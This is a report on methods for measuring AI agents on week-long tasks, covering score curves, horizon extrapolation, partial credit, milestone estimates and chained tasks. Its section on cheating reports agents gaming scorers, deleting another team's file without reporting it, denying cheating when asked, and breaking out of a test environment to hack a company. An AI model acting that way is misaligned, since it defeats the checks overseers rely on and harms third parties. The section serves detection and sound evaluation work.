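|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Practice data and validation programs |
| Software engineering | 36 | Tests and measurements of speed |
| Optimization puzzles | 19 | Local tests, then hidden cases |
| Professional work, such as finance and law | 19 | Detailed grading criteria |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | A program that checks proofs |
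| Games and simulators | 8 | Scores from each game |

EdgeBench's recorded estimates of expert effort average 57.2 hours per task and go up to 320 hours. They aren't human baselines in METR's sense, because someone who has spent 57 hours on an optimization puzzle may still be able to improve the answer, so there is no single time at which the task is done. An agent's EdgeBench score is therefore not evidence that it has a 57-hour horizon.

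The agent works in one isolated environment and submits its work to another, which holds the hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The evaluation software also scores the work at fixed intervals without notifying the agent. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task, for a total of about 24,000 hours of running time. Runs of 28 and 72 hours on some tasks, along with other experiments, brought the total to roughly 38,000 hours. At the hourly cost of the two MirrorCode runs described above ($6 and $18), this would cost roughly $200,000 to $700,000.

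Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's best score so far followed a simple curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is how long the agent has been running, S_max is the score it would eventually approach, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula has the same shape as METR's success curve, but in METR's curve t is how long the task takes a person.

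ByteDance Seed explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small gains, in which each gain the agent makes helps it reach neighboring ones. Progress therefore depends on both x, the share of gains made so far, and 1 − x, the share still to be found. In the simplest version, every gain helps equally with every other, which gives dx/du = βx(1 − x), where u is the logarithm of running time. The solution is the curve above. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that progress depends on proportional increases in running time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve.

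The curve could save money by letting evaluators stop runs early. ByteDance Seed fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and used it to forecast the rest of the 12-hour run. For all five models, the typical error was below one point on a 100-point scale. Stopping at 6.5 hours would have saved about 11,000 of the 24,000 hours in the main experiment, or perhaps $60,000 to $200,000.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because average scores change little late in a run. For example, a hypothetical agent with S_max = 60, t_mid = 2 hours and β = 1 would score 46 after 6.5 hours and 51 after 12, so a forecast of no progress after 6.5 hours would be wrong by only about five points. The actual forecast also covers less than a doubling of running time. ByteDance Seed found that the same formula fits 28-hour and 72-hour runs closely, but fitting a curve to a finished run is easier than predicting the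 end from the beginning.

Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The average error was 0.390 points for the chosen formula and 0.404 for the worst of three alternatives with the same number of adjustable values. Curves that agree over the first 12 hours can approach different final scores, so S_max may not reliably show what an agent could achieve with unlimited time.

Forecasts of the average also can't replace complete runs on a pass-or-fail suite, because scores on individual tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. An agent that has made no progress by hour six may solve the task in hour eleven, and measuring a time horizon depends on counting that as a success. Several short runs can't replace one long run either, because agents did better when they kept working than when they started afresh. Early stopping is therefore most useful for ranking models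 across a large set of tasks, with a few full-length runs to check that the forecasts still hold.

### Extending the horizon curve past 30 hours

Tasks of several weeks raise a question about METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. In their reanalysis of METR's results, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty from who answers what correctly. In this analysis the AIs are the test-takers:

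log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × difficulty of the task

The difficulty of a task is a function of the time it takes a human, plus a deviation for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. METR assumes this function is a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and tested the predictions on task families left out of the fitting. The spline model was more accurate than the straight-line model on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two models were nearly identical for the strongest AIs.

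The straight line therefore looks sound up to about 30 hours, where the data end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it continues. Longer tasks could be barely harder for an agent than 30-hour ones, or much harder. The following example takes an agent with a 30-hour horizon and a steepness of 1, and varies only what happens to difficulty beyond 30 hours:

| Difficulty beyond 30 hours | Chance on a 40-hour task | Chance on a 200-hour task |
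|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 50% | 50% |
| Rises as before | 43% | 13% |
| Rises twice as steeply | 36% | 2% |

For a 40-hour task, the three cases give similar predictions, and an evaluator would need a large number of tasks to tell them apart. Using the old curve to predict success on week-long tasks is therefore a fairly small extrapolation. At 200 hours, the predictions differ by a factor of more than 20. If difficulty stayed flat, a slightly better agent could also go from a horizon of 30 hours to one of several hundred, and the trend would appear to rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability.

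METR's newer suite includes tasks in this range, but its estimated human times make the question hard to settle. If an evaluator labels some 50-hour tasks as 200 hours and some 200-hour tasks as 50, agents' success rates will differ less between the two labels than between the two true lengths. Success rates that stay flat as labelled length increases could therefore mean that longer tasks are no harder for agents, or that the estimates are poor. Timing people on a few tasks at each length would help show which explanation is right, and this is a better reason to pay for human baselines than measuring one task's length exactly.

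MirrorCode's results hint that the kind of task matters too. Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which at a steepness of 1 implies about a 5% chance of success on a 5.8-week task. Opus 4.7's near-perfect result on gotree doesn't refute METR's curve, because Opus 4.7 is a newer model and gotree is one favorable example out of 25. But it does suggest that rebuilding a program is easier for agents than other work that takes people equally long. Outside software, human time can be a much worse guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's earlier finding that human time correlated only weakly with AI success on questions about videos.

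### When the agent cheats

An automatic score shows only that the work passed the test. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a bug in the scoring program or by looking up an answer they were not supposed to have. In June 2025, METR described models that did this on its tasks even though they could explain, when asked, that it wasn't what the user wanted.

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Each agent goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's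 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A scoring program that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

These rates don't carry over directly to week-long tasks, where an agent has more opportunities to cheat and perhaps more reason to, because honest success is less likely. Even a moderate rate can distort a measurement of long tasks. Suppose an agent has a true horizon of 10 hours and a steepness of 1, and it cheats its way to an undetected pass in 10% of the runs it would otherwise fail:

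| Human time for the task | Honest passes | All passes | Share of passes that are cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 92% | 1% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 28% | 29% |
| 200 hours | 5% | 14% | 67% |

Cheating hardly affects scores on the short tasks, because the agent can do nearly all of them anyway, but most of the apparent successes on the longest tasks are false. The longest tasks determine how long a horizon an evaluator can claim for the best agents, and the suite usually has the fewest of them.

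Evaluators can block some methods in advance. MirrorCode cuts agents off from the internet and the original code, and EdgeBench keeps its hidden tests in a separate environment. But isolation can fail, and the damage can go well beyond a wrong score. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts.

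Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a dependable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The remaining option is to read the record of what the agent did. METR's reviewers do this for flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores before anyone calculates a horizon. In the 40-hour row above, 100 runs would include 20 honest passes, 8 cheats and 72 failures. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 20%, and leaving them out gives 22%. The first option treats the agent as unable to do tasks that it might have solved honestly. The second discards data, mostly from tasks the agent found hard. An evaluator can report both figures, and a wide gap would be a sign that the horizon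 depends on how cheating is scored.

Reviewers will also miss some cases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched transcripts from its past evaluations with an AI tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. It warns that the tool may have overlooked others. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of labeled transcripts, contains 103 examples of agents getting around a task's constraints without being prompted to. It also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be harmless but didn't read. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which would mean nearly 500 runs with some undetected problem, though not all would involve cheating.

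An agent's cheating rate also affects the cost of testing it. The suite of 30 week-long tasks, with six runs each, produces 180 runs. Assuming that an automatic check catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, two reviewers spend two hours each on every flagged run, at a cost of $1,100 per run. If the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the check flags about 10, nearly all of them false alarms, and the review costs $11,000. If it cheats in 62.8%, the check flags about 105 and the review costs $116,000. At that higher rate, the check also misses about 11 cheating runs, which is enough to make an estimate based on 180 runs unreliable.

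### The bias toward checkable work

Even without cheating, a suite of automatically scored tasks would not be a representative sample of week-long jobs. Evaluators choose these tasks because a program can check the results, and such tasks tend to have clear instructions and a fixed goal. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Training makes the bias stronger. Companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and a program that can score a test can also supply the reward. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Agents are therefore likely to improve fastest on the tasks that are cheapest to test. They could have a 3.6-month doubling time on those tasks and progress much more slowly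 on others. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that records of real use inside AI companies show this pattern.

Automatic scoring can also miss defects in the work it covers. In August 2025 METR reported that agents often write code that scores well but isn't ready for use, because of poor formatting, too few tests or low overall quality. In a week-long project, someone would have to fix those problems before anyone could build on the code, and the agent's score doesn't account for that time.

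## Giving credit for stages of an unfinished task

Most of the computing budget for a hard test is spent on tasks the agent fails. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, and between 83% and 99% of each model's estimated computing cost went to tasks it never solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. Pass/fail scoring records every unsolved task as a zero. Partial credit gets more information from these failed runs by scoring the share of the task that the agent completed.

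### Milestones, rubrics and weights

A milestone is a stage of a task that an evaluator can check separately. Some tasks have milestones that the agent must reach in order. For example, it must train a model before measuring the model's accuracy. An agent that reaches stage eight of such a task must have passed the first seven, and the evaluator can start more runs at stage eight to learn how hard that stage is. A rubric is a list of requirements for the finished work, which the agent can often meet in any order. A rubric score of 80% could therefore come from many different combinations of requirements, and there may be no natural point from which to start another run.

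PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, was an early benchmark that used rubrics to grade long tasks. Agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. The rubrics divided this work into 8,316 small requirements, arranged in trees so that scores for small requirements combined into scores for larger ones.

Tasks with automatic checks can use a simpler formula. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, calculate the score for each task as a weighted average:

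R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here K is the number of subtasks, r is the score for a subtask (between 0 and 1) and w is its weight. Some subtasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a service responds on the right port. Others have a continuous score, such as how closely a reproduced measurement matches the original. In games, the score can be the fraction of levels the agent wins. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight where necessary.

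There is no neutral way to set the weights. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) weights each subtask by how critical it is, which requires a judgment about every subtask. Counting everything equally also involves a choice about what to count. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on organizing and presenting what they find, divides tasks into milestones and milestones into steps, and defines four scores. Suppose a task has one milestone with a single step and another with nine steps, and the agent gets the single step and six of the nine right:

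| Way of scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| Full success, with every step right | 0% |
| Share of milestones with every step right | 50% |
| Share of all steps right | 70% |
| Average of the two milestones' scores | 83% |

The same work can earn anything from 0% to 83%, so partial scores from benchmarks that count differently aren't comparable.

### What a partial score measures

Suppose a task has ten stages in a fixed order. The agent passes each stage with probability 0.9, and the run ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. The average share of stages completed is

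(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) / 10 = 59%

Someone deciding whether to hand the task to an agent needs the 35% chance of success, because a project with four stages missing may be useless. The average progress of 59% is useful for comparing agents and for tracking improvement before any of them can finish. Anyone who mistakes it for the chance of success will overestimate that chance by 24 percentage points.

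Partial credit is most informative when agents rarely finish. The table adds two weaker agents to the example:

| Chance of passing each stage | Full completion | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |

If an evaluator runs each of the two weaker agents 30 times, there is a 41% chance that neither ever finishes the task. But one agent gets 1.3 stages further than the other on average. That gap is 2.4 times its standard error, so 30 runs each would usually be enough to show which agent is better.

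Stage scores from complete runs don't improve the estimate of how often an agent finishes. Suppose in 100 runs of a two-stage task, 80 pass the first stage and 40 of those pass the second. Multiplying the two pass rates gives 80% × 50% = 40%, the same as the share of runs that finished. To estimate full completion more precisely, the evaluator needs more attempts at the later stages.

### Estimating rare success from separate stages

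An evaluator can get those attempts by starting the agent partway through the task. This is the milestone method, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, attribute to Phuong and colleagues, who introduced it earlier in 2024. The method was intended for very difficult tasks, including dangerous ones where even a small chance of success matters. The estimate is a product:

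P(full success) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the agent's measured success rate on the first stage, and each later p is its success rate on a stage when all earlier stages are complete.

For example, if an agent passes each of three stages 10% of the time, it finishes one run in 1,000. An evaluator who makes 100 full runs has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each stage, about ten will pass per stage, and multiplying the three pass rates gives an estimate of about 0.1% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. Most full runs would end at the first stage, so the same 300 stage attempts would be enough for about 270 runs. The standard error from those runs would be 0.19 points, about three and a half times as large.

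Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favor the method. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. The estimates agreed with the true success rates on nine of the ten tasks when they counted a run as successful only if the agent got every milestone right in the set order. The estimates were consistently too low when they counted every run with a correct final answer, and for seven tasks the true rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval.

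Agents sometimes complete the stages in a different order, skip a stage or find another way to the answer, and the product leaves out successes reached in these ways. If an agent finishes 10% of runs by the expected route and another 5% by a different one, even a perfectly measured product gives 10% instead of 15%.

*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging problems, shows that stages that look essential may not be. It compares Claude Opus 4.6's finished solutions with separate checks of its plans and the parts of its programs. When the plan and the parts were both correct, 5 of 7 solutions passed, but 3 of 22 also passed when both were wrong, because the agent corrected its mistakes along the way. An estimator that required a correct plan and correct parts would give those 22 tasks no chance of success.

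The starting point for later stages can also cause errors. Phuong and colleagues started those stages from a solution written by a person, while Højmark and colleagues used the agent's own successful attempts at the earlier stages. A person's tidy code may be easier to build on than code the agent would have written, which would make the estimate too high.

Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can also hide a connection between them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple case. Suppose an agent picks a sound approach in 10% of runs and then passes both stages of a task, but otherwise fails both. It finishes the task 10% of the time. Testing each stage separately from a prepared starting point would give a 10% success rate for each, and multiplying the two would give only 1%. The multiplication is exact if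 every milestone is necessary and each later attempt starts from a fair sample of the agent's own earlier successes. In a week-long software project, some milestones are often unnecessary, and starting from such a sample is expensive.

When an agent never passes a stage, Phuong and colleagues fall back on an expert, who reads the agent's proposed next actions from most to least probable and picks the first one that would help. The further down the list the expert goes, the lower the agent's estimated success rate. But each step at least halves the estimate, even when the agent's first proposal is right, so an agent that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimate of at most 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to agents' true success rates.

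Two papers from 2026 extend the statistics. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every attempt at every stage. They use a four-stage task from Phuong and colleagues, on which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each stage. Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of success in a single complete trial below 1 in 2,700. A determined user would try more than once, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many stage attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the stages it has passed. The lower figure is more relevant to week-long work because agents usually save their files, and it offers little reassurance for a task that needs at least four attempts.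 The result holds only if there is no other route to the goal and the prepared starting points are at least as favorable as those the agent would reach alone, so the calculation doesn't correct the bias that Højmark and colleagues found.

The second paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), uses a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly copies the attempts that have come closest to a rare event and continues from them. The technique produced fewer estimates of zero than simpler methods, and its estimates were often more accurate. It needs a measure of how close an attempt is to success, but not a list of stages written in advance. The paper tests it on rare language-model behaviors, which are much cheaper to sample than week-long runs.

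### Current designs and scores

For the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues generated 120 candidate tasks and kept 46, including reproducing experiments, repairing data pipelines and playing long games. They tested the tasks on one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and adjusted them until they were hard for it but still possible in principle. They then gave each of 17 models 90 minutes per task. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.5, fully completed 20% of the tasks and had an average score of 51%.

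Of the 782 runs, 50 scored at least 95%, which the benchmark treats as a pass, and 241 scored below 5%. The other 491 made some progress, including 90 that scored between 75% and 95%. Ten models completed no task fully, so a strict pass/fail score would have tied them for last place. The rankings by average score and by passes were similar but not the same (a correlation of 0.74), so the choice of measure affects which model looks better.

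The October 2026 successor has 77 tasks, and Li and colleagues doubled the time limit to three hours. Thirty of the new tasks require the agent to reconstruct a working scientific or engineering tool from examples of what it does. The agent sees six scenarios and is scored on three hidden ones. A six-stage ladder gives credit for partial success. On these 30 tasks, the average score across all models was 65% with the ladder and 22% without it.

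GPT-6 Astra had the best results on the full set, with an average score of 69% and 43% of tasks fully completed. These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the successor also fixed faults in the original tasks. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on all 77 tasks cost an estimated $30,581 at list prices, without any discount for text the model had already processed.

Scoring the work every 30 minutes showed how agents progressed during a run. Agents took more than an hour on 42% of the tasks they solved. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. In 65 runs, the final score was more than five points below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where later moves can undo earlier progress. For an agent that works for days, regular scores would help an evaluator distinguish slow progress from none and decide when to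 stop paying for the run. Both versions of the benchmark limit the agent's running time and provide no human completion times for the tasks, so their scores can't be converted into time horizons.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) uses rubrics to grade agents on 200 web tasks based largely on real people's browsing histories. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. The tasks have 1,225 requirements in total, or about six each. An AI model drafted most of the requirements and the instructions for checking them, and the researchers reviewed every one. A second AI model graded the agents' runs one requirement at a time, using their screenshots and actions. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best scores, meeting 69% of requirements on average and all of them on 45% of tasks.

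Multiplying rubric scores would have greatly underestimated how often the agent completed whole tasks. The agent met 69% of the requirements, so if they were independent, it would have completed a typical six-item task about 10% of the time. The actual rate was more than four times as high, because the agent met every requirement on some tasks and very few on others.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the steps that agents complete on cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours, or half a working week. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven unfinished attempts therefore averaged about 18. Help Net Security's *AI cyber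 capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model finished 6 of 10 attempts in later tests, but with only ten attempts each time, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Test and best agent | Full completion | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: Grok 4.5 | 20% | 51% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0: GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 69% |
| Odysseys: Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 69% |
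| AISI's 32-step range, April: Claude Mythos Preview | 30% | 69% |

Three of the four agents have the same partial score, but their full completion rates range from 30% to 45%, so a partial score alone is a poor guide to how often an agent finishes.

### Objections to partial credit

Easy stages can inflate a partial score. If the first three of ten stages are routine setup, an agent that can do nothing else still gets 30%. One remedy is to weight stages by how long they take a person. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each stage it reaches, and so a 35% chance of finishing all ten. With equal weights, its average credit is 59%. If the first nine stages take a person two hours each and the last takes 22, the weighted average is 47%. Weighting by time requires knowing how long each stage takes a person, which is even harder to find out than the time for the whole task.

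Scores also depend on what is checked. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the strongest agent's replies were acceptable 92% of the time. Across the 16 runs, agents took the right actions on between 70% and 90% of the tasks where this applied. Grading only the reply overstated strict success by about 11 percentage points for the four systems compared. Li and colleagues limit easy credit by giving most of the weight to harder, hidden cases and little to the checks the agent can see. Evaluators could also report the score an agent would get for setup alone, so that readers know the effective baseline.

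A low score on a late stage may only mean that the agent never reached it. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, and in the later tests it finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts. Similarly, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing earlier results but had mostly failed to obtain any. The paper recommends reporting both the rate of full completion and the success rate among runs that reached the stage. The second figure has a selection effect, since the runs that get that far tend to be the good ones.

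Fixed stages also penalize agents that take another route. An agent that solves a problem in one step may get no credit for the four it skipped. Evaluators can avoid this by checking the finished work instead of the steps, as both versions of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench do, and by giving full marks for any valid solution. This works less well for unfinished runs, because an agent halfway along an unexpected route may have produced little that passes the checks. The problem is likely to grow as agents improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network in which the designers planted no route, so a list of expected stages would have been hard to write. Both models solved it in every completed run.

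Telling the agent the stages can give away the plan. Working out what needs doing may be a large part of a week-long job, and an agent given a list of ten milestones doesn't have to work that out. The Odysseys instructions average 272 words and name specific websites and search criteria, so they leave less to plan than an ordinary request. Hiding the stages from the agent solves most of this problem, if the instructions still specify what the finished work must do.

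Feedback can leak information even when the stages are hidden. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, when an agent declares that it has finished, the software checks the work and lets the agent continue if the work falls short. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra declared itself finished 24 times on average. An agent working for a customer would not have this check and might deliver the unfinished work the first time it declared itself finished.

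AI graders make mistakes too. Jang and colleagues had people grade 120 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and compared their verdicts with those of an AI rubric grader. The two agreed on 92% of individual requirements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A different AI grader that gave a single verdict on the whole run had a kappa of only 0.51, so breaking the judgment into small parts probably helps. Even so, people failed about 10% of the runs that the rubric grader had passed in full.

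Longer rubrics give a grader more chances to err. The Odysseys grader marked as met 96% of the requirements that people considered met. If its errors were independent, it would give full marks to perfect work 78% of the time with six requirements, but only 9% of the time with 60. A week-long task could plausibly have 60 requirements. However, the grader recognized 97% of the fully successful Odysseys runs, which suggests that its errors cluster in a few runs, so the true rate for 60 requirements is probably higher than 9%.

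Evaluators can estimate the error rate by regrading a random sample of verdicts. Thirty week-long tasks with 60 requirements each, run six times, would produce 10,800 verdicts per model. If an expert at $275 an hour needs five minutes for each verdict, checking all of them would cost about $248,000, while checking a random sample of 300 would cost about $6,900. If the error rate were 8%, that sample would estimate it to within roughly three percentage points.

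Partial credit can also mislead evaluators when companies train agents on the same kind of credit. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, find that pass/fail results become less informative as tasks get longer, and that both trainers and evaluators have responded by scoring individual steps. They warn that trainers and evaluators may share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress. If a company rewards a model for producing code that compiles, and an evaluator gives credit for the same thing, the model's score can rise without the model finishing tasks more often. Evaluators could at least detect this if they published every model's full-completion rate alongside its partial-credit score.

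## Building long tasks from short ones, or having AI write them

Partial credit makes long tasks more informative, but someone still has to create them. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in 2025, they observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. If that is right, evaluators can test this weakness by making short tasks longer, without inventing 40 hours of original work. They do this in three ways. They can also have an AI model write the whole task.

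| Method | What the evaluator builds | How it learns the human time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks in a row | Almost nothing, if the short tasks exist | Adds up the times for the parts |
| Tasks whose outputs feed later ones | Connections between the parts | Adds up the times, plus an allowance for the connections |
| A simulation that covers months | One large environment, which can run for any number of simulated days | Has to time people separately, or do without |
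| Whole tasks written by AI | Little, but experts review the drafts | Times people or estimates, as for any other task |

An evaluator that joins 40 one-hour tasks it has already timed avoids nearly all of the $88,000 that a week-long task costs in the earlier example. The estimate of the total time is also more precise. If each task has three successful attempts, the 80% range shrinks from a factor of 1.8 for a single task to about 10% in either direction for the total. But the evaluator would not have checked whether people slow down by the fourth day.

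A series of independent tasks doesn't meet METR's definition of one long task, because 40 people could each do one of them. When later tasks use the results of earlier ones, a mistake in the third hour can ruin the work done in the thirtieth, as in a real project.

### The constant-failure-rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work, however far it has got. If its chance of getting through one hour is q, its chance of getting through t hours is q multiplied by itself t times. The 50% horizon, h, is the length at which this product reaches one half, so the formula becomes:

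S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

S(t), the chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours, halves with every additional h hours, so h is the half-life. Ord found that this model fitted METR's early results reasonably well. He explained the fit by proposing that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

The next table applies the formula to a 40-hour task and compares it with METR's logistic curve at a steepness of 1.

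| 50% horizon | Success per hour (constant rate) | Success at 40 hours (constant rate) | Success at 40 hours (logistic curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 2.4% |
| 4 hours | 84.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% | 6% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 98.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 124 hours | 99.4% | 80% | 76% |

The two curves nearly agree for agents that can already do week-long tasks but differ enormously for weaker agents. Evaluators can't find out which curve is right by running the weaker agents, because distinguishing a 0.1% success rate from zero takes thousands of runs.

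Existing results provide an easier test of the constant-rate model, which predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is always 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter, so success falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

One likely reason is that agents succeed much more often on some kinds of task than on others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 1 hour on half of the tasks in a suite and 40 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about 4 hours. The constant-rate model, given a 4-hour horizon, predicts 0.1% success on 40-hour tasks, but the true rate is 25% because the agent still completes half of the easier kind.

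*Beyond pass@1* cites a result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of retail customer-service tasks in a single attempt. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on 2% of them. It did so on 25%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

If an agent always fails a third of an evaluator's one-hour tasks, a random chain of 40 tasks has about a 1 in 11 million chance of containing none of those. The agent would score zero, and the evaluator would learn nothing about how it handles long work. A better design uses only tasks that the agent nearly always passes individually. If it passes each one 99% of the time, it should finish 67% of 40-task chains. If it finishes only 40%, the 27-point shortfall measures the effect of length itself.

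### Repairing errors and compounding them

The constant-rate model counts only fatal mistakes, so an agent can make other mistakes and fix them. An agent with a 40-hour horizon can make a fatal mistake in only 1.7% of hours, so if it makes a serious error in 10% of hours, it must repair 83% of those errors. Agents do sometimes recover. On the scientific imaging problems described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally reached a correct solution from a wrong plan and faulty parts. Recovery is probably easiest when the agent can run a reliable test at any time, as in rebuilding a program, and this may help explain why agents do so well on that kind of work.

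Some errors make further errors more likely. *Beyond pass@1* notes that a confused agent tends to stay confused, which breaks the assumption that each step fails independently. The paper also tries to detect when an agent becomes confused by looking for a sudden jump in how disorderly its choice of tools is. Among the ten open models it tested, the most capable ones had such breakdowns in up to 19% of runs, which the paper attributes to their more ambitious strategies.

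If the failure rate rises during a run, short tests will overestimate how often an agent succeeds at long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in the first hour, and the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points every hour after that. It would finish 86% of ten-hour tasks. An evaluator who assumed a constant failure rate would predict from that result that the agent would finish 56% of 40-hour tasks, but it would actually finish 30%.

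Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for this effect in a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so only execution could go wrong. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Even models that were almost perfect at the start became less accurate as the run went on. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and found that the models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not.

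The last finding is encouraging because nearly all current agents reason before they act. The experiment also shows how much small improvements in accuracy matter. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Reasoning models may still build on their own mistakes in harder work, where an error is less obvious than a wrong sum.

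### Lengthening the same task

Most comparisons of short and long tasks are flawed because the tasks differ in more than length. *Beyond pass@1* compared tasks that take people under five minutes with tasks that take at least two hours. Average partial credit fell from 90% to 44% in software engineering, but only from 74% to 71% in document processing, so a single hourly failure rate can't describe both. But the short software tasks were small bug fixes and the longest included moving code from Python 2 to Python 3, so the fall in software could come from difficulty as much as from length.

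Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, instead lengthen existing tasks. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so a purchase that can be made in eight steps counts as an eight-step task even if an agent takes 50. For database and operating-system tasks, they insert steps that the agent can't skip, such as permission checks or filters. For web tasks and simulated robots, they combine several independent tasks into one. The agent then has to keep track of all of them, and may have to check that stacking one set of blocks didn't knock over another.

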